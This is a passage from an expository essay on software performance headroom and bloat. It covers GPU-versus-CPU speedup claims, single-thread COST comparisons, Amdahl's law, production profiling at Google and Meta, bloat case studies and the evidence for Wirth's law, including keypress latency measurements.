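| Kernel | Earlier claim | Both chips tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Option pricing by random simulation | 50 | 1.8 |
| Fluid simulation | 114 | 5.0 |
| Fourier transform | 40 | 3.0 |
| Sparse matrix times vector | 50 | 1.9 |
| Histogram | 40 | 1.7 |

The roofline model shows why the earlier figures were implausible. The GPU's memory bandwidth was 141 billion bytes per second, 4.4 times the CPU's 32 billion. The GPU's peak rate for 32-bit arithmetic was 3 times the CPU's, or 9 times for a program that could use all of the GPU's special arithmetic units. A kernel that uses both chips well should therefore run less than 10 times as fast on the GPU as on the CPU. Only one kernel exceeded that, a collision test used in physics simulations. It ran 15 times as fast because it used GPU circuits built for looking up surface textures. Sorting and one other physics kernel ran faster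 on the CPU.

Each earlier claim in the table is 13 to 28 times the corresponding tuned result, which is in the same range as the Ninja gap. The match is rough because the earlier studies used other chips, but Lee and colleagues report that many studies had compared optimized GPU code with unoptimized CPU code, and that some had used a laptop CPU. Much of the GPU advantage these papers presented was headroom in the CPU program.

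Lee and colleagues worked for Intel, which sold the CPU and had no strong GPU of its own. mrb objected in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth* that they had compared a recent CPU with a two-year-old GPU. A newer GPU would have raised the ratios, though hardly by another factor of 20. However, the test also favored the GPU by leaving out the time needed to copy data to and from its memory.

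A blog post that reused Intel's title, *Debunking the 100× GPU vs. CPU myth* (2010), describes finding the same problem while trying to reproduce one paper's "incredible results". The paper's CPU tests used the reference version of LAPACK, a standard linear algebra library, although the chip maker's tuned version was ten times as fast. The post put the GPU's real advantage at a factor of about 2.5.

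Dickson and colleagues at D-Wave also tuned a GPU version of their simulation, and their final CPU program was twice as fast as that version. If they had compared the tuned GPU program with their original CPU program, as many papers did, the GPU would have been four to six times faster.

### One laptop thread against a cluster

Software for analyzing very large datasets usually spreads the work over a cluster of machines. Its designers often report scalability, meaning how much faster a job finishes as they add cores. McSherry, Isard and Murray (2015), in *Scalability! But at what COST?*, pointed out that waste can improve this figure, because unnecessary work that many cores can share increases the speedup from adding cores. They proposed reporting a system's COST (Configuration that Outperforms a Single Thread), the hardware it needs to beat a competent program running on one core.

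"Scalability! But at what COST?" compares published times for several systems with the times of simple single-threaded programs doing the same tasks on a high-end 2014 laptop. One dataset was a graph of Twitter users with 42 million nodes and 1.5 billion links. The tasks included PageRank, which scores each node according to the scores of the nodes that link to it, and connected components, which finds groups of nodes that can reach one another.

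| System | Cores | PageRank, 20 rounds (seconds) | Connected components (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spark | 128 | 857 | 1,784 |
| Giraph | 128 | 596 | 200 |
| GraphX | 128 | 419 | 251 |
| GraphLab | 128 | 249 | 242 |
| Laptop, simplest program | 1 | 300 | 153 |
| Laptop, improved program | 1 | 110 | 15 |

The improved PageRank program does the same arithmetic but reads the links in an order that keeps both ends of successive links close together in memory, so more of the data it needs is already in cache. It also keeps the links in main memory, while the simplest program reads them from disk each time. Reordering the links took 179 seconds, so it saves time mainly when someone uses the same graph repeatedly.

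For connected components, the improvement came from a better algorithm. The cluster systems used label propagation, which gives every node a number and keeps passing the smallest number to neighboring nodes until no number changes. This can take many passes over the links. The laptop's faster program used union-find, which merges groups as it reads the links and needs only one pass. Label propagation is popular on clusters because it fits a programming model in which each node uses only information from its neighbors.

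These times let us separate the two sources of waste. GraphLab used 128 cores for 242 seconds, or about 31,000 core-seconds. The laptop needed 153 core-seconds with the same algorithm, roughly 200 times less, and switching to union-find cut that by another factor of 10. The factor of 200 is not strictly headroom, because the hardware differs. Cluster cores are often slower, and a cluster must spend time on communication that a laptop avoids.

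The choice of data structure can also change the result considerably. McSherry and colleagues describe two versions of union-find on Naiad, another cluster system. The one that stored its data in hash tables needed about 100 cores to beat the single thread, and the one that used plain arrays needed 10. The hash-table version was slower but scaled better, and it could handle nodes with arbitrary identification numbers, while arrays need the numbers to be close together.

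McSherry and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons are not always fair. A cluster system may keep running when a machine fails, work with a company's existing software or handle problems the laptop program cannot. The Twitter graph is less than 6 gigabytes, so it hardly needs a cluster. Their results are strong evidence that the published systems wasted processor time, but they do not show that a laptop could replace a cluster on data hundreds of times larger.

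### Amdahl's law

Most of the measurements so far concern kernels or small programs that do one thing. A larger program also reads files, checks input, moves data around and waits for other machines. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up one part:

speedup of the whole program = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the original running time spent in that part, and s is the factor by which the part gets faster. Suppose matrix multiplication takes 30% of a program's time and a programmer makes it 50,000 times as fast:

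1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 50,000) ≈ 1.43

Deleting the multiplication would speed up the program by practically the same amount as optimizing it. Improving one kernel can make a whole program ten times as fast only if the kernel takes up at least 90% of the running time. For a factor of 50,000, it must take up at least 99.998%, as it does in a demonstration program that runs only the kernel.

Warne and colleagues use Amdahl's law to estimate the benefit of parallel hardware. Here f is the share of work that can run in parallel, and s is the number of cores or the vector length. If 5% of a program's work must run in sequence, 18 cores can make it at most 9.7 times as fast. The MIT matrix program ran 17.97 times as fast on 18 cores, which implies about 0.01% of its work was sequential.

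The same formula shows how the Ninja gap shrinks in a whole application. If a kernel takes 80% of the time and an expert makes it 24 times as fast, the application becomes 4.3 times as fast. The kernel then accounts for only a seventh of the remaining time, so speeding it up further would help very little.

### Large systems in production

Large internet companies have measured where their processors spend time by using profilers, which check at intervals which function a program is running. *Profiling a warehouse-scale computer* (Darago, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2015) examined live jobs from thousands of applications on more than 20,000 Google machines over three years. According to a summary by the Computing Community Consortium (2015), which promotes computing research in the United States, individual applications had no significant hotspots, meaning no small part of the code took up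 most of the time. But a few low-level functions shared by many applications accounted for nearly a third of all processor cycles.

By Amdahl's law, making those shared functions twice as fast would make the whole fleet about 1.2 times as fast, and removing them entirely would make it at most 1.5 times as fast. The rest of the time was spread across many different pieces of code. The processors also completed fewer instructions per cycle than they do on standard benchmarks, partly because they often had to wait for the program's instructions to arrive from memory. The hardware therefore had spare capacity, but engineers could not recover it by rewriting one loop.

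Meta's *Strobelight* (2025) describes a profiling service that runs on all the company's production machines. Among other things, the service records which way branches in a program usually go, so that the compiler can arrange the code accordingly. Meta does this for its 200 largest services, and some of them need up to 20% fewer processor cycles as a result, a factor of 1.25.

The service also helped an engineer find an accidental copy in one of Meta's largest advertising programs. A line of C++ copied a whole list each time it ran, when it only needed to refer to the existing one. The engineer fixed it by adding one character, "&", which saved an estimated 15,000 servers' worth of capacity a year. A saving that large can still be a small percentage of a company's total computing, and someone using a small program with the same mistake might never notice it.

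Changes to the surrounding system can help too. On its ad servers, Meta (2026) replaced the Linux scheduler, which decides which task each core runs next, with its own. The new scheduler prioritizes work that a waiting request depends on and tends to keep related work on the same cores, where the data is more likely to be in cache. The servers ranked 1.1% more ads with 1.6% less processor use, a combined factor of about 1.03. The time within which 99% of requests finished one stage of the process fell by 28%. Meta estimates that the change saves 3.28 megawatts of power.

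Meta (2024) reported a larger gain, getting 35% more work from the same resources after improving how it used the busiest 5% of the servers that run its advertising models. *Capacity Efficiency at Meta* (sysdesign-wiki, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its wider efficiency program has recovered "hundreds of megawatts of power".

These savings are only a minimum for the headroom. In an April post on the efficiency program, Meta (2026) says its tools were finding problems faster than engineers had time to fix them, which suggests that some known savings had not yet been made. Small gains also compound, so twenty successive improvements of 3% make a program 1.8 times as fast.

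### The range of factors

The baseline often matters more than the type of program.

| Program | Baseline | Speedup reached or possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix multiplication | Python loops | 3,000 on a laptop; 53,000 on an 18-core server |
| Matrix multiplication | Tuned library | At most 1.25 to 1.8, measured against peak |
| Gene simulation | Loops in R | 27 without leaving R |
| Kernels with much independent work | Plain C or C++ | 24 on average, up to 53 |
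| The same kernels | C or C++ with parallel and vector directives | About 3 on average |
| Spin simulation | Optimized C++ on several cores | 9 to 12 |
| Analysis of the Twitter graph | Fastest listed 128-core system | 2.3 for PageRank and 13 for connected components, using one core |
| Large internet services | Version already in production | About 1.03 to 1.35 per published improvement |

When a competent programmer has written numerical code in C without thinking much about the hardware, it is reasonable to expect that optimizing it would make it 10 to 50 times faster on a multicore chip. If the program already uses all the cores and vector instructions, the expected speedup falls to about 3 times, although it was still around 10 for the spin simulation. There is much less evidence for large everyday applications, because people who publish speedups mostly choose kernels they expect to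 improve.

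## What software bloat is and what it buys

Software bloat is computation or memory that a program uses beyond what its task requires. In large everyday applications, engineers more often find many small pieces of work that do little or nothing for the user, and seldom one slow kernel to rewrite. Bloat accounts for only part of a program's headroom. For example, a C program that multiplies matrices on one core of an 18-core server leaves 17 cores idle but may do no unnecessary work. The Python loops for the same task do a great deal of unnecessary work, mostly in the interpreter's lookups and type checks.

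Researchers use "bloat" for two problems. *Power-Performance Implications of Software Runtime Bloat* (Bhattacharya, Rajamani and Gupta, 2010) studies programs that use more resources than they need while running. *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2025) studies code that a program loads but never executes. Unnecessary work uses processor time for as long as the program runs. Unused code mostly takes up storage, memory and loading time, so deleting it may not make a long-running program noticeably faster.

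### Features, safety checks and defects

Critics of bloat often count the resources used by features that users want. The original IBM PC displayed 25 lines of 80 characters and had 4 kilobytes of video memory. Larus compares it with a low-end computer of 2008, whose screen had 1,280 × 1,024 pixels. At 4 bytes per pixel, one screenful takes 5.2 megabytes, or about 1,300 times as much. With the extra memory, users got pictures, readable fonts and overlapping windows. Someone who only wants to read plain text could call most of that memory bloat, so bloat, like headroom, has a definite meaning only for a specified task.

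Safety checks also take time without producing any visible result. A bounds check compares an index with the length of a list, so that a request for item 12 in a list of ten stops the program instead of reading unrelated memory. A null check catches a reference that points to nothing. Larus reports that together they added about 4.5% to running time in Singularity, an experimental operating system from Microsoft Research, so removing them would gain little speed. The checks are also part of the task if the program is meant to be hard for attackers to take over.

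Plain defects are harder to separate from bloat. The accidental copy that an engineer at Meta removed by typing "&" was unnecessary computation, so it fits the definition, but nobody loses anything when a mistake like that is fixed. Most bloat comes from code that works as intended, and removing it usually means giving up something useful, such as compatibility with older programs or a general-purpose library that saved weeks of work.

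### How a date becomes 70 objects

In *The Diary of a Datum*, IBM researchers Mitchell, Sevitsky and Srinivasan (2005) traced this kind of bloat in Trade, a benchmark that imitates a stock brokerage's website. Converting one purchase date from an incoming message to a field in a Java object took 268 calls to methods (routines attached to objects) and created 70 new objects.

The program extracts the date text from the message and looks up the routine for dates. That routine removes the time zone and milliseconds, copies the remaining characters into a new string, and passes it to SimpleDateFormat, a class in the standard Java library. SimpleDateFormat splits the string into year, month, day, hour, minute and second, and uses another library class, DecimalFormat, to turn each piece into a number.

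DecimalFormat can read any decimal number, so it looks for a decimal point and for the letter E used in scientific notation. It also checks whether the month number fits into a 64-bit integer. Because the result could be a whole number or a fraction, it wraps the result in an object, which SimpleDateFormat then has to unwrap. Converting a few digits takes six steps, three of which are needed only because DecimalFormat is so general.

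SimpleDateFormat returns a Date object, which stores a time as a count of milliseconds. The message-handling code restores the time zone and milliseconds and builds a Calendar object, which stores the same time both as a count and as 17 separate fields. The application then converts the Calendar back into a Date. Mitchell and colleagues count 58 transformations in the conversion to a Calendar, 36 of them in the layer furthest from the application.

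The whole web request, which displays ten stock holdings with current prices, took 46,971 calls and created 7,407 objects. Fetching the holdings accounted for 10,952 of the calls and 1,492 of the objects. If all ten purchase dates required the same work, handling them accounted for about a quarter of the calls and almost half of the objects used to fetch the holdings.

Each layer is reasonable on its own. Framework developers write a large body of reusable code on which other programmers build applications. They cannot know how people will use it, so they make it general. The application's programmers see one call that converts a date and have no easy way to find out how much work it does. Tuning the application afterward is also difficult, because the excess work is spread across many small calls in different frameworks and is rarely in one slow method. Mitchell and colleagues took their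 counts after IBM's programmers had tuned the Trade application and after just-in-time compilation. But they counted calls and objects rather than seconds, so we cannot tell from their counts how much faster a direct conversion would be.

Bhattacharya and colleagues measured how much energy temporary objects use. They ran SPECpower_ssj2008, a standard benchmark that runs a Java business program and compares the work done with the power consumed. Each transaction created about 8 kilobytes of temporary objects, or 8 gigabytes per second on a server that handles a million transactions per second. About half came from one line of code, which copied lines of text into new strings for a log. Reusing the strings from the previous transaction increased the work done per unit of energy by 7% to 59% across their tests, with the largest gain on an IBM server at full load. Most of the effect came from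 better use of caches and main memory.

A beginner could have made this change, but the just-in-time compiler could not, because it could not determine that the program would never need the old strings again. The drawback was that, to reuse the memory, the researchers had to get around Java's guarantee that a string never changes after its creation.

Long-lived objects in the same benchmark had a different kind of overhead. Only 38% of their memory held data. Headers that describe each object took 29%, and pointers and other bookkeeping took the rest.

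A higher-level language also adds memory overhead that does not grow with the data. Larus wrote a program that only displays "Hello World" in both C and C#, a language that manages memory automatically and checks for many errors. The C# version occupied 6.7 megabytes of memory, about five times the 1.3 to 1.4 megabytes for C. Part of the difference comes from features that the program does not use. For example, C# programs can inspect their own structure while running, so the runtime system keeps descriptions of that structure even if the program never uses them. The difference was only about 5.4 megabytes, so it would not make a program with a gigabyte of data five times as large.

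### Code that never runs

Most programs rely on shared libraries, files of ready-made routines that several programs can use. Library authors add features to attract more users, although each user needs only a few. *MergeShuffle* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2026) cites a survey of Ubuntu desktop programs that used the standard C library. The average program needed about 5% of the library's code, and the VLC media player needed the most, at 18%. In the paper's own tests of nine applications, 82–97% of the library code went unused.

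Their 2025 study measured the same thing in machine-learning frameworks, including PyTorch and TensorFlow. They ran ten workloads, recorded which functions and GPU kernels each one used, and deleted the rest. To train a small image-recognition network, PyTorch loaded 113 libraries totalling 3.8 gigabytes. The researchers could delete 55% of this without changing the results, including 68% of the CPU code and 75% of the GPU code.

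Much of the deleted code was useful to other users. GPUs of different generations need different machine code, and one PyTorch library contained versions for six of them. In every workload, at least 80% of the deleted pieces of GPU code were for a GPU other than the one in the machine. Zhang and Ali-Eldin distinguish such code, which is unnecessary only for a particular user, from code that nobody could need. PyTorch's developers could ship a separate version for each GPU, but they would have to build and test every version, and users would have to choose the right one.

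Deleting the unused code saved an average of 2.6 seconds per run, almost regardless of the run's length. It cut an 8-second job nearly in half but made no measurable difference to an 80-minute one. The memory savings were often larger, but loading kernels only as needed, instead of all at startup, is simpler and could achieve many of them. On an NVIDIA H100 GPU, this cut the main memory used by vLLM, a program for running language models, from 13.3 to 10.3 gigabytes. Deleting unused code then saved only another 0.3%.

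These deletions cannot remove bloat that executes. After the researchers deleted everything unused, TensorFlow still had about 340,000 CPU functions for training the image network, while PyTorch had about 43,000 for the same job. Zhang and Ali-Eldin suspect that some of TensorFlow's functions run without doing anything useful. Their tool keeps them because it treats every function that runs as necessary.

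Unused code matters most when a program has to start quickly or move between machines. Many companies distribute software in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) examined 15 machine-learning containers and found that bloat made up as much as 80% of some of them and increased setup time by up to 370%. In the *MergeShuffle* tests, removing unused library code shortened the first run after loading from disk by up to 32%, although it did not help one of the nine applications.

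Removing unused code can also remove a security risk. Zhang and Ali-Eldin recreated the XZ backdoor, malicious code that an attacker had hidden in a widely installed compression library. They recorded an ordinary login to a server and deleted the library code that the login had not used. This disabled the backdoor without breaking ordinary logins. The same method could delete legitimate code that handles a rare error if that error did not occur during the recording.

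### Why nobody removes it

Larus attributes part of the problem to legacy support. Microsoft rarely removed a feature, because some customer might be using it. A study of its Office programs reportedly found that one person might use only 10% of the features, but that all users together used every one. A vendor that kept only the features an average person needs would therefore disappoint almost everybody.

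Large teams make it harder to see who is responsible for a slow program. A programmer can test whether one component gives the right answer, but the component's effect on speed may depend on code written by hundreds of colleagues. Larus describes the resulting slowness as everyone's problem and therefore no one's. Many teams also tune a program only until it runs acceptably on a typical computer. When computers get faster, a program can use more computing power and still meet that standard, so these teams leave performance to the chip designers.

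Niklaus Wirth, the Swiss computer scientist who designed the Pascal language, was less forgiving in *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995). He argued that programmers had given already solved problems much bulkier solutions, and he thought time pressure was probably the most important cause. Good designs usually emerge after several rounds of simplification, but the first company to reach the market tends to beat later competitors with better products. Programmers therefore fix shortcomings by quickly adding code instead of redesigning.

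Wirth also blamed vendors for accepting almost any feature customers asked for, even when it did not fit the original design. Monolithic design made this worse, because the vendor put every feature into one system, so each customer needed memory for all of them. He suspected a commercial motive as well, since customers who find a product hard to understand will pay for support.

The article contains little measurement to support this ranking of causes, but later evidence fits parts of it. The unused GPU code in PyTorch clearly fits, since every user receives code that only some need. The date conversion supports Wirth less well, because its excess came mostly from general-purpose components that programmers had combined to avoid writing new ones, and Wirth favored building systems from reusable modules.

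### Did Oberon do the same job?

Wirth's main evidence was Oberon, an operating system that he and Jürg Gutknecht wrote from scratch between 1986 and 1989, in about five person-years. Its core took up less than 200 kilobytes, including a text editor and a compiler. Wirth contrasted it with workstation software that needed several megabytes or more.

The core stayed small because it contained only basic functions, which other modules could extend. The email module, for instance, could receive, send, delete and list messages, and it used the core's text functions to read and edit them. Oberon loaded a module into memory only when something needed it, and never kept more than one copy. Loading GPU kernels as needed saves memory in the same way.

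Oberon did not offer everything that its competitors did. Users interacted with the basic system entirely through text, without pictures or icons. The 200 kilobytes did not include email and graphics, which were extensions. Wirth and Gutknecht also designed their own programming language and had no earlier version of the system to support. A vendor whose customers expected their existing programs to keep working could not have started over like this.

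Wirth considered icons and overlapping windows "cute but not essential". Many people who began using computers in the 1990s would have disagreed, because these features let them work without memorizing commands. People used Oberon to write documents, develop software and design electronic circuits, and its extensions included a graphics editor and a network with servers. Oberon is good evidence that a modular system can serve someone with modest needs in very little memory. But Wirth did not compare it with another system on the same features, so we can't tell from it how much of a commercial system's size was bloat.

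Wirth accepted safety checks. He credited strict type checking with doing more than anything else to make Oberon possible in so little time. In strict type checking, the compiler verifies that a program uses each piece of data according to what kind of data it is. The compiler makes most of these checks before the program runs, so they barely slow it down.

### The case for leaving slack

Larus argues that programmers traded much of the lost speed for high-level languages and libraries, which let them write programs faster and with fewer errors. Nobody could build a modern system with the handcrafted methods that 4-kilobyte machines required. If a program already runs well enough on its users' computers, halving its use of resources may benefit nobody. Larus does not estimate how much programming time the trade saved, so this defense, too, is mostly qualitative.

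Programmers often support it with computer scientist Donald Knuth's remark that "premature optimization is the root of all evil". *Revisiting Knuth's "Premature Optimization" Paper* (Skarupke, 2025) goes back to the 1974 paper in which the remark appeared. Knuth advised programmers to forget about small efficiencies about 97% of the time, because attempts to speed up unimportant code made programs harder to debug and maintain. He added, "Yet we should not pass up our opportunities in that critical 3 %."

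Knuth had just defended an optimization that made a search loop about 12% faster by checking two items per pass instead of one. He wrote that engineers in established disciplines never treat an easy 12% gain as marginal, though he would not bother with it for a program he planned to run only once. He objected to optimizing before measuring, because programmers usually guess wrong about which parts of a program take the most time. Facebook's *The Mature Optimization Handbook* (2013) likewise treats the remark as part of an observation about leverage and warns against using it to dismiss all performance work.

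Skarupke repeated Knuth's example on modern hardware. With many items, the same change made the loop about 7% faster. With few items, the simpler version was slightly faster in most runs. A well-designed hash table was faster than every loop, even when it held only two to four items. Skarupke therefore recommends using libraries whose authors have already done this kind of optimization. A small gain in a library routine can be worthwhile because many programs call it.

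Knuth's advice works best when a program has a critical 3%. A profiler will find a slow loop, and the programmer can leave everything else alone. But in the brokerage benchmark, the running time was spread across thousands of short calls in different frameworks. A team that postpones all performance work on such a program until it is nearly finished may find no single part worth optimizing, and changing the frameworks at that stage would mean rewriting much of the program.

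### When a speedup pays for itself

Whether an optimization is worth making depends largely on how much computing the program uses. A program that runs s times as fast needs 1/s of the machine time for the same work. If its yearly computing bill is F and the bill is proportional to machine time, the saving is:

yearly saving = F × (1 − 1/s)

| Speedup (s) | Share of bill saved | Saving on $5 million | Saving on $5,000 |
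| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 9.1% | $455,000 | $455 |
| 2 | 50% | $2,500,000 | $2,500 |
| 10 | 90% | $4,500,000 | $4,500 |
| 50,000 | 99.998% | $4,999,900 | $4,999.90 |

Suppose a programmer's time costs $100 an hour and an optimization takes 80 hours, for a total of $8,000. A speedup of 1.1 pays that back within a year if the annual computing bill is above $88,000, while a tenfold speedup needs a bill of only about $8,900. If the bill is $5,000 a year, even a 50,000-fold speedup would take more than a year and a half to pay for itself.

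The formula also shows why very large speedups save less money than their size suggests. The first doubling in speed saves half the original bill, and the second saves a quarter of it. Going from a 10-fold speedup to a 50,000-fold one saves less than 10% of the original bill.

The calculation leaves out some costs and benefits. If the faster program is harder to change, the extra maintenance reduces the saving every year. A company also saves money only if it can give up the idle machines or find other work for them. But the calculation assumes a fixed amount of work, so it leaves out the value of work that was previously too slow to attempt. A researcher whose simulation takes a week instead of two months may be able to test several more ideas.

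### Who pays for the slack

When software runs on customers' own computers, the developer's computing bill is close to zero, so the formula gives the company almost no reason to optimize. The burden falls instead on users, who wait longer and replace their devices sooner. Wirth described customers who bought more memory to run a new release and later, when the machine could take no more, bought a new workstation.

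The cost to users can be much larger than the cost of fixing the program. If a program makes each of its million users wait one unnecessary second per day, they lose about 101,000 hours a year. At $20 an hour, that time is worth about $2 million. This figure is probably too high, because people do not lose productive work every time they wait a second. But even 1% of it, about $20,000, is more than twice the $8,000 cost of two weeks of programming.

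Companies have some reason to limit bloat, because customers can refuse to buy a program that runs badly. Larus notes that Microsoft's marketing staff wanted to keep the minimum hardware requirements for Windows low so that more people could buy it, while its developers had an incentive to raise them. Pressure from customers is weaker when they cannot tell which program is slowing down their computer, or when they depend on a program that has no good alternative.

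Large internet companies pay for the servers that run their software, so they keep most of the savings from making it more efficient. This is why Meta can justify assigning engineers to a 3% improvement. Developers of a free library, by contrast, may save a little time by including code for every possible user, while thousands of other people use more memory and wait longer for the software to load.

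Some bloat also makes more work for developers. Programmers who use other people's libraries have to keep updating them, including libraries their program no longer needs. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Bloated Java Dependencies* (Soto-Valero, Durieux and Baudry, 2021) found that 22% of the library updates developers made in the projects studied were to unneeded libraries. Once a library that a project had listed directly became unnecessary, it stayed unnecessary in all later versions 89.2% of the time, which suggests that the developers could safely have removed it.

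## Wirth's law and the evidence for it

In a 1995 article, Wirth credited the saying now called Wirth's law, "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster," to the computer scientist Martin Reiser. It was one of two half-joking "laws" he listed about the state of the software industry. He attributed the other, "Software expands to fill the available memory," to Parkinson. Later writers dropped Reiser's name. By 2008, Larus was quoting a slightly different wording as Wirth's law, citing a 2003 magazine article. Larus also quoted an anonymous version about the heads of Intel and Microsoft, "Grove giveth and Gates taketh away."

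Wirth thought people stated such laws so generally that they were "neither provable nor refutable". His own figures were mostly about size. Around 1970, a text editor could fit in 8,000 bytes, an operating system had to fit in the same space, and a compiler had to fit in 32 kilobytes. By 1995, editors needed about 100 times as much, and operating systems and compilers needed megabytes. Wirth believed this software would have been unusable if hardware had not become a thousand times faster.

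These figures do not establish the law. Growth by a factor of 100 in 25 years is about 20% a year. Wirth also reports that Intel's processors became 335 times as powerful between 1978 and 1993, which is about 47% a year. If editors had slowed in proportion to their size, they would still have run faster on each new computer. Size is also a poor guide to running time, since programs often load code they never run.

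### Three readings

To test the law, we have to decide what it claims. Suppose hardware becomes H times as fast over some period, and new software takes S times as long as the old software to do the same task on the same machine. Someone who replaces both the computer and the software then waits S ÷ H times as long as before. The table shows what this means when H is 1,000.

| Reading | Example of S | Time for the task |
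| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial absorption: software uses up some of the hardware gain | 100 | One tenth as long |
| Standstill: software uses up all of it | 1,000 | Unchanged |
| Slowdown: software uses up more than all of it | 3,000 | Three times as long |

Taken literally, Reiser's sentence means that computing is getting slower overall. Many people who repeat it mean only that new computers don't feel faster, or that programmers have wasted some of the hardware gain. Few would dispute the last claim, but it would be true whether programmers had wasted a little of the gain or nearly all of it.

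Hardware components also improved at different rates. Larus reports that main memory access times improved by only about 7% a year, while processors improved by 40% or more. Over ten years, memory would become about twice as fast and processors at least 29 times as fast. Disk access times lagged too, so a program that spent most of its time waiting for a disk would hardly have sped up even if it had not become bloated.

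### What Windows required

In 1997 Nathan Myhrvold, a senior Microsoft executive, proposed four laws of software, beginning with "Software is a gas!", by which he meant that it expands to the limits of the hardware. The source code of Windows NT was doubling every 866 days, or growing about 34% a year, and browser code was doubling every 216 days. Myhrvold thought hardware also depended on software, because people bought new computers to run new programs.

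Larus compared this idea with the later history of Windows. The source code quadrupled in the roughly two years between Windows 3.1 and Windows 95, but its growth then fell far behind Moore's law. Windows Vista had 1.46 times as many lines as Windows XP, which came out about five years earlier. Growth at the Moore's law rate of 40% a year would have given a factor of 5.4.

Microsoft's hardware recommendations for Windows rose much faster than the amount of code in it. From Windows 3.1 to Vista, the recommended processor speed and memory grew at about the same rate as transistor counts, and recommended disk space grew even faster. This difference suggests to Larus that most of the hardware gains went into things other than more code, such as new system designs and programming languages.

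The recommendations are weak support for the standstill reading because they were a compromise between Microsoft's developers and its marketing staff, which makes them a poor measure of what Windows needed to run equally well. If a company recommended whatever a cheap new PC contained, its recommendations would also follow Moore's law, however efficient its software was. The recommendations also don't measure how long tasks took. A PC that met Vista's requirements might have opened a folder faster or slower than one that met Windows 3.1's, and Vista did much more than display folders.

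The SPEC CPU benchmarks, a suite of standard programs that engineers use to compare processors, measure how long the programs take to run. In Larus's data, the best score for single-processor PCs on the suite's integer programs rose 52-fold in a little over ten years, nearly as much as if performance had doubled every two years. Better compilers accounted for a small part of the increase. Anyone who kept using the same compute-heavy program therefore got almost all of the hardware gain.

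Most people also moved to newer programs. The organization behind SPEC replaces the programs in the suite every few years, and Larus cites a comparison by Kejariwal and colleagues of the 2000 and 2006 versions on Intel's Itanium processors. The processors completed 1.29 instructions per cycle on the newer suite, down from 1.65 on the older one, and missed the first-level cache about a quarter more often. Kejariwal and colleagues attributed this to larger and more complex programs.

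The drop in instructions per cycle alone makes a program 1.28 times slower. Six years of 40% growth makes a processor about 7.5 times as fast, so this loss used up only a small part of the gain. The full value of S could be much higher, because the newer programs may also have needed more instructions for the same task.

### From keypress to screen

The best-known evidence for an actual slowdown comes from the engineer Dan Luu, who felt that new computers responded more slowly than those of the 1980s. Luu (2017), in *Computer latency*, used a 240-frame-per-second camera to measure the delay on each computer between pressing a key and seeing the character appear in a terminal, a window or screen that shows only text. Each frame lasts about 4 milliseconds, and Luu's table gives the delays in steps of 10 milliseconds.

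| Computer | Year | Delay (milliseconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commodore PET 4016 | 1977 | 60 |
| TI-99/4A | 1981 | 40 |
| Apple IIe | 1983 | 30 |
| SGI Indy | 1993 | 60 |
| iMac G4 with Mac OS 9 | 2002 | 70 |
| Custom PC, screen at 165 Hz | 2014 | 50 |
| Custom PC, screen at 60 Hz | 2014 | 80 |
| MacBook Pro | 2014 | 100 |
| ThinkPad X1 Carbon with Windows | 2016 | 150 |
| ThinkPad 13 with ChromeOS | 2017 | 70 |
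| PowerSpec G405 with Windows 10 | 2017 | 200 |

Tyson (2017) reported in *Modern computer complexity has heavy impact on keyboard latency* that Luu had concluded that almost every computer and mobile device on sale responded to input more slowly than common models from the 1970s and 1980s. The PowerSpec took almost seven times as long as the Apple IIe, according to figures that The Mac Observer reproduced. Yet until October 2017, no computer on the market had faster single-threaded performance than the PowerSpec. The Apple's processor ran about 30,000 cycles in its 30 milliseconds, while a 4 GHz core runs 800 million in 200 milliseconds, so a shortage of computing power can hardly explain the delay.

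Much of the delay comes from the keyboard and the screen. Luu found that modern keyboards commonly check their keys 100 to 200 times a second, compared with an effective 556 times for the Apple IIe. PC Gamer's *The latency problem* quotes Luu's finding that the median modern keyboard adds as much delay as a fast 1970s machine needed for the entire process. This is a slowdown in hardware, although modern keyboards contain small programs.

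We can estimate the screen's share of the delay from the custom PC, which Luu tested at different refresh rates. The delay was 80 milliseconds at 60 Hz, 60 milliseconds at 120 Hz and 50 milliseconds at 165 Hz. Each refresh takes 16.7 milliseconds at 60 Hz and 6.1 milliseconds at 165 Hz, a difference of 10.6 milliseconds. The total saving of 30 milliseconds therefore corresponds to waiting for about three refreshes, which would account for nearly 50 of the original 80 milliseconds. This estimate is rough because the measured delays are rounded.

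Software affects how many times the screen refreshes before a typed character appears. On a modern computer, the keypress goes through several programs, which pass data to one another through buffers (temporary storage areas) and take turns on the processor. The Apple IIe had none of this, but it also did less. It had no overlapping windows to combine into one picture, and it could not let a dozen programs share a screen safely.

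Luu measured whatever devices were at hand, so the table is not a representative sample. Counting video frames by hand also makes it hard to see how much the delay varies from one keypress to the next. thume.ca's *Measuring keyboard-to-photon latency with a light sensor* (2020) describes a device that detects screen changes electronically, built partly to solve this problem.

Informal measurements by Ink & Switch, a research group that studies software tools, cover some of the same computers. The group notes that people begin to notice a delay after tapping a touchscreen at about 70 milliseconds, but it knew of no study that had found a threshold for typing. If the two thresholds are similar, many users would notice the delay on the MacBook Pro but not on the Apple IIe.

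Most of the newer machines listed were slower at this one task, but the slowdown does not represent computing in general. Displaying a character takes so little computation that a faster processor could not have improved it much, and designers of keyboards, screens and operating systems all added delays. The 2014 PC with a fast screen beat the Commodore PET, which suggests that modern software need not cause long delays.

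### Software that became faster

Wirth's law does not hold for every program, because programmers sometimes make software faster on computers people already own. JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, originally ran through interpreters. From about 2008, browser makers added just-in-time compilers, and existing scripts ran much faster after a free update. The vectorized quicksort and Meta's server improvements also made software run faster on the same machines.

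Programmers may then use up the gain. Faster JavaScript made it practical to write desktop programs as web pages, and Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms that Windows 11 will be faster on 8GB RAM PCs* (2026) reports that such programs now dominate desktop software. Each one includes its own browser engine, so a user who runs several has several engines in memory. This saves developers work but uses more of users' memory, which mattered less when memory was cheap.

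### The memory shortage of 2026

Demand from AI companies has raised memory prices, and PC makers have responded by selling more laptops with only 8 gigabytes. This is a natural experiment. If cheap hardware allows software to grow, software companies should make their programs use less memory when memory becomes expensive.

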